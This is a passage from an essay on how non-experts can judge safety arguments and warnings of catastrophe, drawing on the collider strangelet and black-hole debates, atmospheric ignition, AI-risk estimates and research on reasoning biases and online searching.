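The comparison is incomplete because an error in the argument would not itself make strangelets dangerous. The 0.3 per cent still has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster given an error, and the product exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if that chance is above about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Brookhaven's own reviewers, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gave reasons to think that chance very small. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a disaster, each of which they thought unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, a collision would have to be able to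 make one, and the lump would have to carry a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei repel a positive one.

The four theoretical arguments don't depend on supernovae. Jaffe and colleagues noted that the assumptions needed to defeat the cosmic-ray bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. The physicist Adrian Kent found several such assumptions but agreed, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), that they did not affect the theoretical arguments. However, the four arguments are not fully independent, because they all draw on the same difficult theory of how quarks behave.

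Some mistakes in the debate could be detected without any physics. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the result did not show this. An upper limit on the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, multiplied by 500 million years, is 1, which would allow the Earth's destruction to be certain. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but with six billion people alive, that limit allowed 600,000 expected deaths.

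After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew these remarks, recalculated their bounds and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They now relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response, but believed that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original.

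Kent also warned against treating the figure of one in 10,000 as an estimate of the risk, which would exaggerate the danger. The figure is an upper bound, and the true risk could be anywhere below it, including zero. A newspaper could easily confuse the two.

#### Why survival is weaker evidence than it seems

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), published five years after the Brookhaven collider started running, identified a different kind of flaw, in the argument from the Earth's survival. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, because nobody is left on the planets that were destroyed. Even if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers who happened to exist would still look back on billions of years of safety. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it appears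 to be.

The flaw most weakened the argument about vacuum decay. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues concluded from this that the chance of the collider causing vacuum decay was below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But vacuum decay travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere and survive. Arguments based on other planets and stars are stronger, because people could safely observe the destruction of a distant star.

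Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a way to repair the argument, based on when the Earth formed. That was about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From this they ruled out a rate above one per billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. The Brookhaven review suggested that natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as a collider, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² per year.

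Kent objected to the repair too, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a catastrophe can strike only after a planet has formed, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whether it formed early or late, so its formation date is not evidence of how often catastrophes happen. The date is evidence only if the catastrophe also stops planets from forming later in the same place, which few of the proposed disasters would do. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They use the formation date for vacuum decay and rely on surviving planets and old stars for the other dangers. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand. On the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions it was only ten, which would raise the ceiling to 10⁻¹⁰.

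This history supports Ord and colleagues' claim that impressive safety arguments can contain errors that experts miss for years. But none of the errors gave a new reason to think that a collider could destroy the Earth, so the history is much weaker evidence that the chance of disaster is high when a safety argument contains an error.

#### Three layers of argument about black holes

The argument that colliders would not make dangerous black holes changed several times. At Brookhaven, physicists had argued that gravity was far too weak for a collision to make a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the dispute, describes how theorists then suggested that if space had extra dimensions, the Large Hadron Collider might make one every second. In a 2003 CERN study, physicists accepted that this could happen but argued that the black holes would evaporate at once through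 Hawking radiation, an effect Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 but nobody had observed. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped to establish the idea, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

An outsider might reasonably become suspicious when the conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing. The people involved may have started from the conclusion. But new theories had raised new questions, and the next answer was much stronger because it didn't rest on a single reason. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built the argument in layers, each of which assumes that the one before has failed:

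1. Microscopic black holes should decay almost instantly. Hawking radiation predicts this, and so does the more general principle that an object made from ordinary particles can fall apart into them again.
2. If they don't decay, most of them should carry an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. Both have survived for billions of years.
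3. If the black holes neither decay nor keep their charge, the outcome depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. Below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to live. Above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, which are dead stars dense enough to trap even uncharged ones. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

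The two halves of the third layer overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so a modest error in either would not leave a gap between them. Giddings and Mangano also made their assumptions as unfavourable to safety as they could, using the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star.

Layers of argument give less protection if one mistake can defeat several of them, but the connection between the first two layers here helps. A black hole would lose its charge through a quantum process very similar to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the radiation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, in which case the black holes would stay charged and get stuck in the Earth.

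Mangano worked at CERN and co-wrote its safety review with four others. The review relied on this paper for its treatment of black holes, so the two documents shouldn't count as separate checks. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) provided a better check in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, which repeated the analysis for a proposed collider several times more powerful. They used an improved method for estimating how many black holes the Earth would trap, considered new ways in which nature might produce them, and ruled out stable charged ones.

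#### How safe is safe enough?

Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it settled the matter. They asked how small the chance of disaster given an error would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

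They stressed that these numbers were only an illustration. According to a correction in Reason, Ord personally put the risk from switching on the collider between one in 10,000 and one in a million, which implies between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths. Sandberg later wrote on Wikipedia's talk page for "Safety of high-energy particle collision experiments" that the paper criticised the risk assessment and did not claim a relevant risk.

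The 0.15 per cent looks much less bold given what else would have to be true for a catastrophe to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance that the collider can make black holes, a one in a thousand chance that any it makes are stable, and a 1 per cent chance that stable ones lose their charge. The product is one in ten million, before counting the evidence from white dwarfs. If that evidence has a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken, the risk falls to one in a billion, or about 6.5 expected deaths. These guesses could be wrong too, but each is easier to question than a single guess about what happens if "the argument" fails.

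The physicist Mangano objected more generally that he could apply Ord's figure of one in a thousand "to everything", Reason magazine reported from a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Ord replied that it was meant only for experiments that might end humanity, but when the reporter asked for a second example, he had none. Carroll (2008), another physicist, in *Talking About LHC Safety*, compared the worry to refusing to open a jar of tomato sauce because nobody can prove that it doesn't contain a virus that will kill everyone.

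Ord and colleagues answer a version of this objection about dropping a pencil. Nobody has proposed a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally likely to cause a catastrophe, and the two tiny risks cancel. This reply works for the pencil and for Carroll's other example, aliens who will destroy the Earth unless CERN turns on its collider. It works less well for the sauce, since germs do grow in food. But people have opened billions of jars, and small outbreaks from sauces would have given plenty of warning. Colliders fall somewhere in between, because someone had described a mechanism, but physicists had good reasons to reject nearly every part of it.

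The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept a report's figure of one in a billion. The revised estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

Their argument is strongest against extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Even if the chance of an error were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given an error were also one in a trillion, the total would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. It would therefore be a mistake for a reader to adopt 10⁻⁴⁰ as her own probability, but she can still conclude that the risk is very low,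 as the evidence from stars and several branches of physics suggests.

Some of the evidence has improved since the colliders started running. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that a search at Brookhaven found no candidate strangelets. Ellis and colleagues used Brookhaven's measurements to show that the collisions behave like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, in which a strangelet is extremely unlikely to form. These results test a particular step of the feared scenario, the formation of a strangelet, so they are more informative than the Earth's survival so far.

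### Igniting the atmosphere

Outsiders such as Kent could find mistakes in the collider arguments because the physicists had published them. Outsiders could not do this when the physicist Edward Teller, while working on the first atomic bomb, calculated that the explosion might be hot enough to start a runaway fusion reaction in the air. Teller took the worry to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* calls Bethe an authority on fusion. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and later said that he had not believed it "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

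In 1946, a year after the first test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against atmospheric ignition in a Los Alamos report. A fusion reaction can spread only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the air loses energy. According to the report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, losses to radiation exceed the gains at any temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed a rate that they thought too high. They still called for more work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

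The report circulated at Los Alamos but remained classified until 1973. Meanwhile, the public heard a much more alarming account from the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would give such a number, and found nothing like it in the 1946 report. In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

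A reader in 1959 could have noticed that three in a million was suspiciously convenient, since it fell just below the limit Compton had chosen. She could not have discovered that the real argument was much stronger, because the people who could explain it had kept it secret. Insiders had checked the calculation and corrected Teller's early mistakes, but she would have had to take that on trust.

Anyone with the right training can now repeat the calculation. *Atmospheric Ignition* (Fotedar, Owusu-Boamah and McCrea, 2024), published in a journal for undergraduate physicists, puts the probability of starting a chain reaction at 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁹. This too is the probability if the argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake is far greater, whether students or professors wrote it. The agreement between separate calculations is better evidence than how small this figure is.

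### Using the same formula on warnings

Warnings can be flawed too. Suppose an argument makes a catastrophe seem 90 per cent likely, but a reader thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the argument is sound. If it isn't, she would give the catastrophe a 1 per cent chance for other reasons. Her credence should be

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.277

or about 28 per cent. This is far below the 90 per cent that the argument offers. It is also far above what she might feel entitled to after deciding that the argument is probably wrong.

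Doubt about an argument can change the estimated risk much more when the argument is a reassurance than when it is a warning. A one in a thousand doubt about a reassurance can multiply the estimated risk by a thousand. Someone who halves her confidence in a warning, from 30 to 15 per cent, also roughly halves her credence in the catastrophe, to about 14 per cent. To bring that credence down to 2 per cent, she would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the argument fails.

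Estimating the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent takes as much care as estimating it at 30 per cent. Refuting one argument for a catastrophe does not show that it won't happen, since there may be better arguments for the same conclusion. Someone who rejects an argument should ask how likely they would think the catastrophe was if they had never heard that argument.

She must also avoid counting the same doubt twice. The six probabilities that Carlsmith multiplied to get a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe already included doubts about each premise. P(A) should cover only what the premises leave out, such as a missing step or a badly framed question. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such a fault, and would put the risk at 2 per cent in that case, her total is 4.4 per cent. If she would put it at 20 per cent, the total is 8 per cent. So an error in Carlsmith's argument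 could mean the danger is greater than he estimated.

Some people dismiss warnings as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action by pairing a tiny probability with an enormous loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny. A sceptic could answer that those probabilities should first be discounted for errors. In the example above, the discounted probability is still 28 per cent, so to call it tiny she would need either a strong refutation or very good grounds for distrusting such arguments.

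### What a non-expert can check

Even without knowing the physics or biology behind an argument, a careful reader can check several things:

- Whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The claim that the Brookhaven collider would be safe for 500 million years failed a simple multiplication.
- Whether a step is missing. Outsiders rarely find gaps without help, but critics usually describe them, and a reader can look up whether the authors dealt with the problem. CERN's review openly discussed the difference in speed between the products of colliders and cosmic rays.
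- Whether anyone answered the main objections. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. *The Black Hole Case* reports that CERN never formally replied, but arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a specialist in gravity, to comment. Nicolai gave specific reasons for considering the argument invalid and inconsistent. CERN posted these comments on a website about its environmental record, where few readers would have thought to look.
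- Whether other people have independently repeated the work. Ord and colleagues also recommend appointing a "red team" to argue that there is a danger while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. A reader can find out whether an institution has done this.

A non-expert cannot check whether Hawking radiation is real, whether a model of a white dwarf is accurate, or whether the designers of an experiment have overlooked a reaction, as Castle Bravo's designers did. She also can't tell whether arguments of a given quality fail once in 100 cases or once in 10,000, and even experts can only guess. Some purely logical flaws are hard to see too. Understanding what is wrong with the argument that "the Earth has survived" takes no advanced physics, yet the flaw went unnoticed in the collider debate for years.

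Finding no flaw in an argument is therefore only modest evidence that it is sound. Suppose the reader of the 90 per cent warning would spot a real flaw four times in ten, and would never mistake a sound argument for a flawed one. If she checks carefully and finds no flaw, her confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 30 to about 42 per cent, and her credence in the catastrophe from 28 to about 38 per cent.

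## Allowing for one's own errors of reasoning

A reader who checks a warning and finds no flaw learns little if she rarely notices flaws. If she catches only one flaw in ten and starts out 30 per cent confident in the argument, finding none should raise her confidence to just 32 per cent. Few people have measured how many flaws they miss, and a skilled writer makes flaws harder to catch.

### When being convinced is weak evidence

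In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how easily he was misled about ancient history. When he was young, Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, convinced him completely. Then the rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was wrong, the replies to them that he was right, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and another to giant waves from a meteor strike, and each theory seemed practically proven. They could not all be true, so Alexander concluded that he was gullible in this field and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. Under this policy, which he calls *epistemic learned helplessness*, a person who knows that she judges a certain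 kind of argument badly stops trying to judge it.

To apply the policy numerically when a claim convinces her, she multiplies her earlier odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance that a true claim would convince her divided by the chance that a false one would. If true claims of some kind convince her 90 per cent of the time and false ones 60 per cent, the ratio is only 1.5. The table shows how being convinced should change her credence, assuming in every case that true claims convince her 90 per cent of the time.

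| Credence before reading | False claims convince her 10% of the time (ratio 9) | 60% of the time (ratio 1.5) | 90% of the time (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 50% |

The last column describes Alexander's situation with ancient history, where he thinks he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and keep the credence he started with. He adds that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right, but the arithmetic doesn't support that, because a ratio of 1 leaves a credence of 10 per cent at 10 per cent.

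Alexander does not recommend the policy for everything, and he trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks that people who are easily out-argued are right to reject any belief that sounds weird, since otherwise a swindler could talk them into anything. But what sounds weird depends on where a person grew up, and in some circles disbelief in astrology sounds weird. He is also glad that some people never learn the policy, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

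Someone who applied Alexander's policy everywhere could never learn from an argument, including his argument for the policy, and would keep any mistaken belief she started with. The philosopher Michael Huemer goes further and argues that laypeople should usually defer on disputed questions instead of thinking critically about them. Both approaches require somebody to defer to. Alexander could defer to archaeologists, but a reader who meets a warning about losing control of AI finds that experts disagree. She would also be treating her starting credence as final if she refused to listen to arguments, even though it may have come from films or friends.

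Someone judging a prediction of catastrophe can allow for her own errors by estimating how easily each kind of claim could fool her. A claim that fails a simple multiplication, such as the Brookhaven collider's 500 million years of safety, will rarely fool her if she checks the arithmetic, but that check won't protect her from a bad argument about quarks. She can also copy Alexander's accidental test by reading the best cases for several mutually exclusive conclusions. If she reads four and finds them all convincing, at least three false arguments have fooled her.

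### Which arguments reach the reader

A reader who judges every argument correctly can still go wrong if she sees a lopsided selection of them. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave this as one of his main reasons for distrusting very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AI was dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into finding arguments that it wasn't.

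Others in his group explained how this could happen without dishonesty. People who find the case for AI risk weak usually work on something else, so the people it persuaded write the answers to common objections. The forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics.

Suppose ten good arguments exist on each side. If full-time researchers find eight of the arguments for their side and part-time critics find two for theirs, a fair-minded newcomer will see eight against two, although the evidence is balanced. Debate may not correct this impression, because each sceptic raises her own objection, the researchers have an answer ready, and the sceptics lose one at a time. They might have won if they had spent years developing their objections and combined them.

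Sempere also distrusted the influence of social setting. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to think AI more dangerous, and he believed that separating people from their normal lives makes them more open to new ideas, true or false. His evidence was personal experience, including a rationality camp where he thought this had happened. He warned that his essay was largely a reaction to views from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 per cent.

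One commenter replied that people had probably put more effort into arguments against AI risk than for it, though the effort was shallower. The commenter also thought that any imbalance mattered less as the debate aged, because the thousandth argument is less likely than the tenth to change the overall assessment. The commenter added that society puts more pressure on people to dismiss the risk than the community puts on them to accept it, because the idea sounds like science fiction. Both accounts of social pressure could be right for different readers, since someone whose friends all expect catastrophe has the opposite error to correct from someone whose colleagues all laugh at the idea.

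A second commenter arrived at a risk of about 5 per cent this century partly by lowering the estimates of more worried people for reasons like Sempere's. A reader who lowers the 5 per cent for the same reasons would be counting those reasons twice.

Selection effects do not show that a view is false. As Sempere's fellow forecasters pointed out, defenders of evolution had also compiled thorough answers to creationists. But selection effects do make one side's repeated wins in debate weaker evidence that it is right. If a clever and motivated community would have built a persuasive case whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio for the existence of that case is close to 1.

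The same reasoning applies to reassurances from people who profit from a technology. A manufacturer can pay staff to work full-time on showing that its product is safe. Engineers who doubt this may leave or never apply, and the company holds data that outside critics would need. The cancer drug studies that Goldman cited fit this pattern, since company-funded work reached unfavourable conclusions far less often. A reader should therefore ask whether a company's safety case would look any different if the product were moderately dangerous. Employees do not always offer reassurance, though. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 warning about the pace of development. For any argument, the reader can ask who had the time and motive to write it, and whether anyone had the same time and motive to reply.

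### What happens when people investigate for themselves

Looking for more information, the obvious remedy for one-sided reading, can make people more likely to believe false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with Americans. In the first, 3,006 people each judged three news articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Searching raised the chance that a person would rate a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30 to 36 per cent.

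In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who first called a false article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 per cent of those who first called it true changed to false. Overall, belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points. The rise was 6.6 points when new participants searched three to six months after publication, by which time fact-checkers could have responded, and 6.7 points for articles about COVID-19. It was 10.7 points in the fifth experiment, which checked that people really had searched.

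That last experiment also recorded people's Google results. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The results were not assigned at random, so this doesn't prove that the sites caused the change, but the search terms suggest how they could have. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches that mentioned famine, 63 per cent of those that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did. Reliable publishers don't use the phrase, which leaves what Aslett and colleagues call a *data void*, a topic or term for which search engines find little except unreliable pages that agree with one another.

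Searching often increased belief in true articles as well. Belief rose somewhat more for true articles than for false ones in the first and fifth experiments but less in the other three, so searching did not reliably help people tell the two apart. A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found that searching can help. Its 104 participants rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

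We can infer little about catastrophe predictions from the size of these effects, because no fact-checker can mark such predictions true or false within a few days. The way people ended up in data voids is more relevant. Most of the AI experts in one survey were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", so a layperson who searches for it will mainly find people who take the idea seriously. She might find a wider range of opinion by using ordinary words, for example by asking whether AI systems try to avoid being switched off.

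People who have read a little may also overestimate what they understand. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* cites earlier findings that opponents of genetically modified food and of vaccines knew little of the relevant science but said they understood it. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Light and colleagues studied seven issues on which there is a scientific consensus. The people most strongly opposed to the consensus knew the least but rated their own understanding highest.

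This finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that overconfidence makes people reject a consensus. It is also hard to apply to AI catastrophe, where there is no consensus to reject, so neither people who expect a catastrophe nor people who dismiss it are comparable to someone who denies that vaccines work. But for both groups, feeling that they understand the subject is poor evidence that they do.

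A third group of experiments tested whether being good with numbers protects people from bias. In 2013 Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of an invented study. For some of them, the study was a trial of a skin cream. Suppose 200 of 300 patients who used the cream improved, and 90 of 110 who did not use it improved. The trial counts against the cream, because only 67 per cent of users improved, compared with 82 per cent of non-users. People can miss this because most users improved, and more users than non-users did. Across all versions of the problem, 59 per cent of people gave the wrong answer.

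The other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. Among these participants, Democrats and Republicans were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics. The difference was 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and 45 points among those who were good with them. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting a wrong first impression if they liked it and doing the full calculation if they didn't.

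Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce that result. If it were generally true, a layperson who improved her reasoning might only become better at defending her own side. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment on five political topics with 2,355 people from a panel that closely represents the US population. Participants showed a political bias, as they were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome. Of the earlier replications they cite, one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. One of the six, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, also found a political bias that did not depend on numerical skill.

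This is fairly encouraging for someone assessing a catastrophe, because learning to check a calculation seems to make people more accurate even when they dislike the result. Kahan and colleagues also thought that very few factual questions become signs of loyalty to a group. When a technological risk does become one, in a political party or a smaller community, both sides should expect some bias. That bias could well exceed nine points, because a prediction about an unprecedented event leaves more room for interpretation than four numbers in a table.

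### Whether to "do your own research"

People who distrust official accounts often tell others to do their own research. Neil Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that many of them are led astray by such research, and that opponents who accuse them of never having done any are being unfair. Some online groups that opposed mask rules during the pandemic, for example, held tutorials on analysing county-level infection data. Plausible falsehoods are plentiful, and seeing through them takes narrow expertise. A specialist in one branch of neuroscience may be unable to assess work in another. Even a layperson who reaches the right answer may not know it, in Levy's view, because she will have met many competing claims that she cannot answer. Deferring to experts usually works much better than doing one's own research and, he thinks, rarely works worse.

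In *Do Your Own Research*, Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022) connect the slogan with a "time of crisis for expertise", in which academics make pronouncements outside their own fields and laypeople take advice from the wrong people. Levy cites an earlier warning from Ballantyne and Dunning that beginners quickly become overconfident, but he thinks the problem is more general than overconfidence. If overconfidence were the whole problem, a careful layperson could investigate freely and then lower her confidence. But if she lacks the skill to weigh the evidence at all, lowering her confidence will not give her that skill.

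Levy allows what he calls *shallow research*, consulting reliable sources written for non-experts to decide whom to trust. Someone troubled by the claims of the Holocaust denier David Irving can read a book for general readers by the historian Richard Evans, without searching German archives herself. She may follow Evans's arguments, but she takes his facts on trust. Levy thinks a layperson who goes deeper should do so to understand the subject, not to test the experts. She should expect to be unable to confirm the experts' view or refute its rivals, and should give little weight to evidence that seems to count against the experts.

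This advice is meant for subjects with a large body of expert knowledge. It suits the question of how influenza viruses attach to human cells much better than the question of whether an AI disaster would become permanent. It can also protect an official position that only looks like expert knowledge. In 1985, an outsider who applied it to NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 would have dismissed her best evidence, the failure record of other rockets.

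However, the lack of a consensus does not make a layperson competent to settle the matter. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* calls deciding between experts oneself the least palatable response when they contradict one another. Levy similarly expects people who rely on themselves to do no better than if they relied on an unreliable authority. If neither a layperson nor the experts can judge a claim well, the layperson should have a wide range of uncertainty about it, whether the best guess is her own or theirs.

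Inquiry can still be worthwhile for a layperson who doesn't expect to beat the experts. UNC's *Playing the Expert* (2023) defends patients who read about their illness before seeing a doctor. They want to relate the doctor's medical knowledge to their own values and history, which they know better, rather than correct it. They also want to notice when a medical opinion contains assumptions that aren't medical. The Brookhaven review made a similar assumption when it called its margin of error "comfortable". Physicists could calculate the upper limit on the risk, but anyone was entitled to question whether it was comfortable. A layperson can also learn which step of an argument the experts disagree about, and find out who has studied that step.

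### Checks on one's own judgement

Before settling on a credence, a reader can write out the best case for the opposite conclusion, in terms its supporters would accept. This may show her that she understands less than she thought. People tend to think they understand how things work in much more depth than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and trying to explain each step weakens the illusion. She may have to construct some of the case herself, since selection effects can leave it undeveloped. The two conclusions can't both be true, so if her version convinces her almost as much as the original argument did, she has learned that a false argument on this subject can easily convince her.

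She can also make predictions. Sempere worried that he had become unable to learn from other people's arguments about AI, and he listed ways he could still change his mind. He could make predictions about AI's progress and see which ways of thinking led to the most accurate ones, try the newest models himself, and defer to people he trusted for independent reasons.

Suppose a warning implies an 80 per cent chance that AI systems will gain some ability by the end of the year, and the sceptical view implies 40 per cent. If they gain it, the odds in favour of the warning should double. If they don't, the odds should fall to a third. The person judging the warning has to write both figures down beforehand, because afterwards both sides may say they expected the result. The test bears only on the steps of the argument it covers, so a correct forecast of what AI will be able to do is weak evidence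 about whether people could recover from a disaster.

A forecaster can check her calibration on everyday predictions. About nine in ten of the events she gives a 90 per cent chance should happen. Sempere mentions meeting someone who was poorly calibrated but still gave a 96 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070.

Other people can catch errors that she would miss. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023), Levy argues that thinking well about what others tell us means thinking with them, and that calling this "autonomy" is misleading. Stagnaro and colleagues' participants were more accurate when the right answer suited them, so a critic who would welcome the opposite conclusion has a better chance of noticing a mistake that supports hers. A friend from the same community has probably read the same arguments and may miss the same errors. Asking a critic to examine a particular step will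 also teach her more than asking for a verdict on the whole prediction. For example, a virologist can say whether a vaccinated worker would shed a hundred times less virus, even if nobody can say with much authority how likely a pandemic is.

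## Learning from past warnings and past reassurances

A layperson can look up how past predictions of technological disaster turned out. If most warnings similar to a new one had come true, she would have a reason to believe it even if she couldn't follow its technical argument. If reassurances from one kind of institution had often been wrong, she would have a reason to discount the next one from that kind of institution. But she can judge a past prediction only if it was definite enough to be right or wrong, and only if she knows what would have happened had nobody acted on it. Many of the best-known cases fail one of these conditions.

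### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build things by placing reactive molecules precisely and could also build copies of themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his warning that artificial bacteria made this way might outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became known as "grey goo".

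Many scientists thought the machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that tools resembling enzymes would work only in water. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) describes a workshop where many participants also thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The following year, a member of the society's expert panel called grey goo "science fiction", according to Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution*.

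Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, also called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", because he had come to believe that small factories without free-roaming replicators would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a dangerous replicator. He had not accepted Smalley's chemistry, and still thought that no physical law ruled out runaway replication. But he was now more worried about what people would choose to make with the technology, including weapons.

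Drexler described what might happen if people built assemblers, and nobody has built one, so grey goo should not count as a failed prediction. An outsider in 2003 could not have judged the chemistry, but she could have seen that the scenario required assemblers to be possible and somebody to want the dangerous kind, and that Drexler and Smalley disagreed only about the first. She could also have noticed that both had reasons to calm the public. Smalley feared that talk of danger would threaten support for research, and Drexler complained that it had hampered serious discussion of his ideas.

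### The year-2000 computer problem

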